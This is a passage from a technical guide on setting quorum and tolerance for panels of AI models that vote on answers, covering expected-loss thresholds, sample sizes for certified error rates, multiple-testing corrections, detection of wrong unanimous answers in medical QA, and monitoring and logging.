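The first two expected losses are equal when 0.0512c = 0.256, so c = 5. The second and third are equal when 0.0064c = 0.416, so c = 65. A quorum of 3 therefore has the lowest expected loss when a wrong answer is less than 5 times as bad as an abstention, a quorum of 4 when it is 5 to 65 times as bad, and unanimity when it is 65 to 1,025 times as bad. Above 1,025, it is best to emit nothing, even when the models are unanimous.

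The same thresholds follow more simply from the rule that an answer should be emitted if its chance of being wrong is below 1/c. Answers that win 3–2 are wrong one time in 5, and answers that win 4–1 are wrong one time in 65, so the thresholds for c are 5 and 65. Each is one higher than the number of correct answers lost per wrong one avoided (4 and 64), because the withdrawn wrong answer also becomes an abstention and incurs that penalty.

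Shared errors lower all these points. *LLMs as a Jury* measured an error correlation of 0.47 between model families. At that correlation, its formula puts the first change at c = 2.3 instead of 5 and the second at 3.4 instead of 65, and emitting nothing has the lowest expected loss when c is above about 12. An answer that wins 4–1 is right only 71% of the time. If c is 10 and the operator assumes independence, they would choose a quorum of 4 and expect a loss of 0.32 per question. The actual loss would be 1.24, which is worse than switching the system off. Requiring unanimity would reduce the loss to 0.88.

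Using measured counts avoids any such assumption. On the 263 journal images in *VERDICT*, a quorum of two gives the lowest loss for c between 1.1 and 3.5, and a quorum of three does for c between 3.5 and 68.5. Above 68.5, emitting nothing gives the lowest loss, so requiring unanimity is never the best choice. The result for unanimity rests on only 59 unanimous images.

### How much data a guarantee needs

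If the true error rate among emitted answers is α, the chance that n of them contain no error is (1 − α)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below α, an operator needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

This requires 299 answers without an error for an error rate of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The requirement for 1% rises to 473 answers if one is wrong and 628 if two are wrong. Only emitted answers count, so a rule with 50% coverage needs about twice as many labelled questions.

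These sample sizes are minimums. A panel with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of a 1% target, would give 299 answers without an error only 22% of the time. An operator who wants a good chance of showing that such a panel meets the target needs a much larger sample.

Estimating a panel's behaviour takes less data than guaranteeing it. With 500 maths problems, the formula in *LLMs as a Jury* gave a 90% interval of 94.4% to 97.1% for the panel's accuracy when it answers every question. With 30 problems from AIME 2024, the interval was 67.0% to 84.1%. A few hundred labelled problems can rule out bad settings, but they can't show that an error rate is below one in a thousand.

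The operator must also choose which rate to guarantee. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) controls the error rate among accepted answers. It picks the loosest threshold at which an upper confidence bound on that rate is at or below the target.

By contrast, *Pause and Reflect* (2026) limits the false acceptance rate, the share of all questions that result in a wrong emission. It uses conformal risk control, which in its standard form accepts a setting with W wrong emissions on N questions if (W + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α. For a 1% limit, 99 questions without a wrong emission are enough. So few are needed because the guarantee holds on average over possible samples, not with 95% confidence for the sample in hand.

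The standard form also assumes that a stricter setting never produces more wrong emissions. Raising the quorum satisfies this assumption, but narrowing the tolerance may not, because it can change which group is largest.

### Correcting for the number of settings tried

Suppose an operator tests 20 settings that all just miss the target, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, at least one passes 64% of the time. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a setting as a set of statistical tests that share one allowance for error. For a target error rate α and a total risk δ, the operator

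1. assumes for each setting that its true error rate is above α;
2. counts its n emitted answers and E errors, and calculates the chance of E or fewer errors if the rate were exactly α;
3. keeps the setting if this chance is at most δ divided by the number of settings.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining setting meets the target, so the operator can use the same data to pick the cheapest one. The method works for any number of parameters, so it can set k and ε together, and it does not assume that the error rate consistently rises or falls as either increases.

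The correction requires a manageable number of extra answers. With δ = 5% and 20 settings, each setting must pass at the 0.25% level. For a 1% target, that takes 597 answers without an error, compared with 299 without the correction. With 100 settings, it takes 757.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a method that avoids dividing δ among the settings. The operator fixes an order in advance, tests each setting at the full δ and stops at the first failure. If the order is poor, the method can stop before it reaches a setting that would pass. For example, unanimity made one error in 59 on the journal images in *VERDICT*. It fails a 5% target, because a rule with a true error rate of 5% would do at least that well 20% of the time. A sequence that starts with the strictest rule therefore stops there. The quorum of three made two errors in 137, for which the chance is 3.0%, so it would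 have passed if it had been tested first. *I-CALM* (2026) reduces this risk by starting at several preset points and dividing δ only among those points.

*VERDICT* used a Learn then Test correction to calculate lower bounds on precision for all its rules at once.

| Rule | Structures emitted | Observed precision | Certified precision, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 263 | 74.5% | 67.7% |
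| Quorum of 2 | 215 | 88.8% | 82.9% |
| Quorum of 3 | 137 | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| Quorum of 4 | 59 | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Quorum of 2, gpt-5.5 as fallback | 242 | 87.2% | 81.4% |

The team chose its two working quorums using the same images on which it reported their results, so the observed accuracy figures are probably too high. The team acknowledges this and judges the system by the bounds instead. For the quorum of three, the data are consistent with an error rate as high as 6%, four times the observed 1.5%. The bound for unanimity is lower than the bound for the quorum of three because unanimity emitted fewer than half as many structures.

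The chemist's later audit was the fresh check required in step 6. It gave a 95% interval of 97.2% to 99.9% for labels with at least three votes. Auditing emitted labels takes less work than building a new labelled set because nobody has to label the rejected images, but it can't be used to measure how many correct answers the rule withheld.

### Detecting a wrong consensus

A certified setting limits the average error rate but does not identify which unanimous answers are wrong. He and Yu's proof implies that votes alone cannot identify them, so any check needs other evidence. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) looked for such evidence in the record of how a medical question-answering system reached agreement and in the reasons behind the votes.

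The system draws eight answers from one model and stops if all eight match. Otherwise it searches medical texts for the disputed point and asks again, for up to eight rounds. Because the votes come from a single model, mainly Qwen3-8B, shared errors should be more common than on a mixed panel. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, the first eight answers matched on 59% of questions (746), and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong (13.4%). On the expert-level MedXpertQA, 79.0% of first-round unanimous answers were wrong.

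The final vote gives almost no warning of a wrong answer, because the system keeps running rounds until the answers match. Wang and colleagues measured each signal by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Final agreement scored 0.512 on MedQA. The number of rounds needed to reach agreement is more informative. Answers settled in the first round were wrong 13.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for those settled in the fourth.

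A score combining 34 measurements from the system's log reached 0.696. The measurements included average agreement over the rounds, how often the leading answer changed, how long a minority answer kept a supporter, and how many retrieved documents were repeats. However, the share of matching answers in the first round reached 0.677 by itself, so most of the improvement comes from the first-round vote.

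When all eight answers match from the start, there is no record of how they converged to examine, so Wang and colleagues used two other checks. The first extracts the concluding sentences of the eight explanations and uses a language model to score how well the sentences in each pair support each other. The second looks for evidence against the answer. The model writes search queries meant to challenge the consensus, the system retrieves up to eight documents, and the model answers eight more times using those documents, with instructions to change the answer only if the evidence warrants it.

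In one case, a patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke. All eight answers named a bacterium typical of infections caught outside hospital. The challenge queries were about infections caught in hospital, and all eight new answers named the correct bacterium.

Across three benchmarks, counter-evidence overturned the majority more often when the unanimous answer was wrong (14.0% to 26.5% of cases) than when it was correct (3.3% to 5.5%). Control tests on MedQA showed that the content of the documents was responsible.

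| What the model received | Wrong consensus overturned | Correct consensus overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and an instruction to re-examine | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Counter-evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Unrelated documents and an instruction to re-examine | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| An instruction to re-examine, no documents | 0% | 0% |

The rates vary by model. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers but also up to 28.3% of its correct ones.

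An overturned consensus is still more likely to have been right than wrong. On MedQA, the rates in the top row correspond to 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones. Rejecting all 41 would only lower the error rate among the remaining answers from 13.4% to 12.2%. Wang and colleagues therefore use the share of the eight new answers that keep the original choice, and add the score for the explanations. Together these reach 0.685, a useful but weak signal.

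To obtain its guarantee, the method sets thresholds separately for questions on which the models agree unanimously at once and those on which they agree later. It abstains when they never agree. It tests 20 thresholds in each of the two groups, so each of the 40 tests must pass at a significance level of 5% / 40, or 0.125%. With 95% probability over the choice of calibration questions, the error rate among answered questions is then at most α in every group that receives a threshold. The guarantee holds however poor the score is, since a poor score only lowers coverage. It requires future questions in each group to come from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

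The threshold in the proof is one of the calibration scores, so the question that sets it isn't a random draw from the questions the system will answer. The test therefore counts only questions with scores strictly above the threshold. Given the threshold, those questions are independent draws from the answered population, so the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution.

For α = 15%, the method answered 55.3% of the immediately unanimous MedQA questions, or about 32% of all MedQA questions, with an observed error rate of 9.0%. With 875 additional calibration questions, it answered 89.2% of the immediately unanimous questions. It could also certify α = 10%, but for only 21.9% of them. The observed error rate did not exceed the target in any of the 50 random splits of the data.

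The 15% target was undemanding, because answering every question in the group would have given an error rate of 13.4%. Proving that answering every question meets the target would take roughly 1,400 labelled questions. Much of the benefit of the extra checks is therefore that they make a certificate possible with less data. They also make a unanimous question take longer, typically adding 114 seconds for the challenge to the 72 seconds for the answer.

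The guarantee is an average over the group, so individual subjects can have higher error rates. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the answers were wrong, although this estimate comes from only 42 questions. When two benchmarks were combined for calibration, no threshold passed because their error rates differed. Wang and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and models of about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to free text or larger models.

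### Rules learned from patterns of agreement

A quorum treats every group of k models alike, although some combinations are more reliable than others. An operator with labelled data can train a program that uses the whole pattern of agreement to estimate the chance that each answer is right. Kallem (2026) did this in *Learning to Trust the Crowd* for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on four benchmarks, with about 3,200 questions for training and validation and 800 for testing.

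The program receives each answer's similarity to the other answers, cluster size, length and reasoning score, along with the model's stated confidence, identity and past accuracy. The best version links similar answers in a graph and learns how much weight to give each link. It then selects the answer it estimates is most likely to be right.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.2% |
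| Best single model | 55.6% |
| Learned rule, logistic regression | 58.0% |
| Learned rule, graph network | 60.3% |

Information about agreement matters most. In another version, based on decision trees, removing the similarity and cluster features lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 54.0%, below the best single model. Removing the models' confidence and past records instead lowered it to 55.3%.

These results need independent confirmation. The paper describes 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that contains only 817. Two of its case studies describe a pair of models as the minority, which can't happen on a panel of three. It also reports a statistically significant gain on every benchmark, but the gain on HellaSwag is about six questions out of 200. That could be significant only if hardly any answers changed from right to wrong.

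The program always selects an answer, so it needs a threshold on its estimated probability of being right before it can abstain. The operator can't assume this estimate is accurate, because when the program estimated an 80% to 90% chance of being right, it was right about 78% of the time. As with k and ε, the operator needs to test the threshold on questions that weren't used in training.

Counting may be enough for a small panel that returns labels. Four models can split into matching groups in 15 ways, and five models in 52. With a few hundred labelled questions, an operator can tabulate how often each common split gives the right answer and reject answers from the splits that do badly. The plain quorum can handle rare splits, which will have too few examples to judge. Kallem notes that a learned rule needs retraining whenever the models change and may reinforce biases that all the models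 share.

### When the settings lapse

A quorum and tolerance set from data apply only to the models, software and questions that produced the data. A provider may update a model without changing its name, the questions may shift towards a harder subject, or the panel may gain or lose a member. When *VERDICT* added a fifth program, for example, the same vote count became a weaker rule. A new prompt or a change to the comparison software can have as much effect as a new model.

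Changing one member can matter a lot. When *LLMs as a Jury* removed each of its four models in turn, the panel's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 70% to as low as 50% or rose to 77%, depending on which model was removed. Those figures come from only 30 problems. On the easy benchmarks, accuracy moved by at most 1.5 points.

An operator can rerun a fixed set of labelled questions every week to see whether the models have changed. The operator can also track coverage on live questions and how often each pair of models agrees. These measures need no labels and can reveal a change in either the models or the questions. A rise in coverage deserves as much attention as a fall, because if an update makes two models more alike, they will also agree more often on wrong answers.

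Only labels can show whether precision has changed. Suppose the operator checks 300 emitted answers each month and investigates if seven or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, this rule gives a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate has risen to 3%, it detects the increase in about 80% of months. After an alarm, or any deliberate change to the panel, the operator should use the strictest tested setting or send answers to a person until new measurements are ready.

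### What to log

The log should allow someone to rerun the coordinator on any past question with different settings. For each question it should hold:

- the exact question, prompt and any documents the models read;
- each model's name, version and sampling settings;
- every raw output, with its arrival time, and every timeout or refusal;
- the converted outputs and the version of the comparison software;
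- n, k and ε, the groups found, and which models belonged to each;
- the emitted value or the abstention, and any fallback or discussion that followed;
- the correct answer, if anyone later establishes it.

The system needs to record the same data for questions it abstains on as for questions it answers. Otherwise, nobody can calculate what it would have answered with a lower quorum or a wider tolerance. If the system runs several rounds, the log also needs to include each round's answers, explanations and searches, because the checks by Wang and colleagues depend on them.

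The public files from *VERDICT* include each program's raw prediction, the number of votes, and the source article and figure for each image. The team used the raw predictions to work out what the panel would have done without its in-house model. The three public programs alone would have produced 5,984 labels, 94.7% as many as the full panel.

The archive did not record every software version, so the team tested whether a rerun would give the same results. It ran the three public programs on 331 images, once on CPUs and once on GPUs, and 988 of the 993 predictions matched exactly. None of the five differences changed whether an answer was right. Hosted language models are less repeatable, and a provider may withdraw an old version, so the stored outputs may be the only evidence of how the panel behaved when the operator chose its settings.
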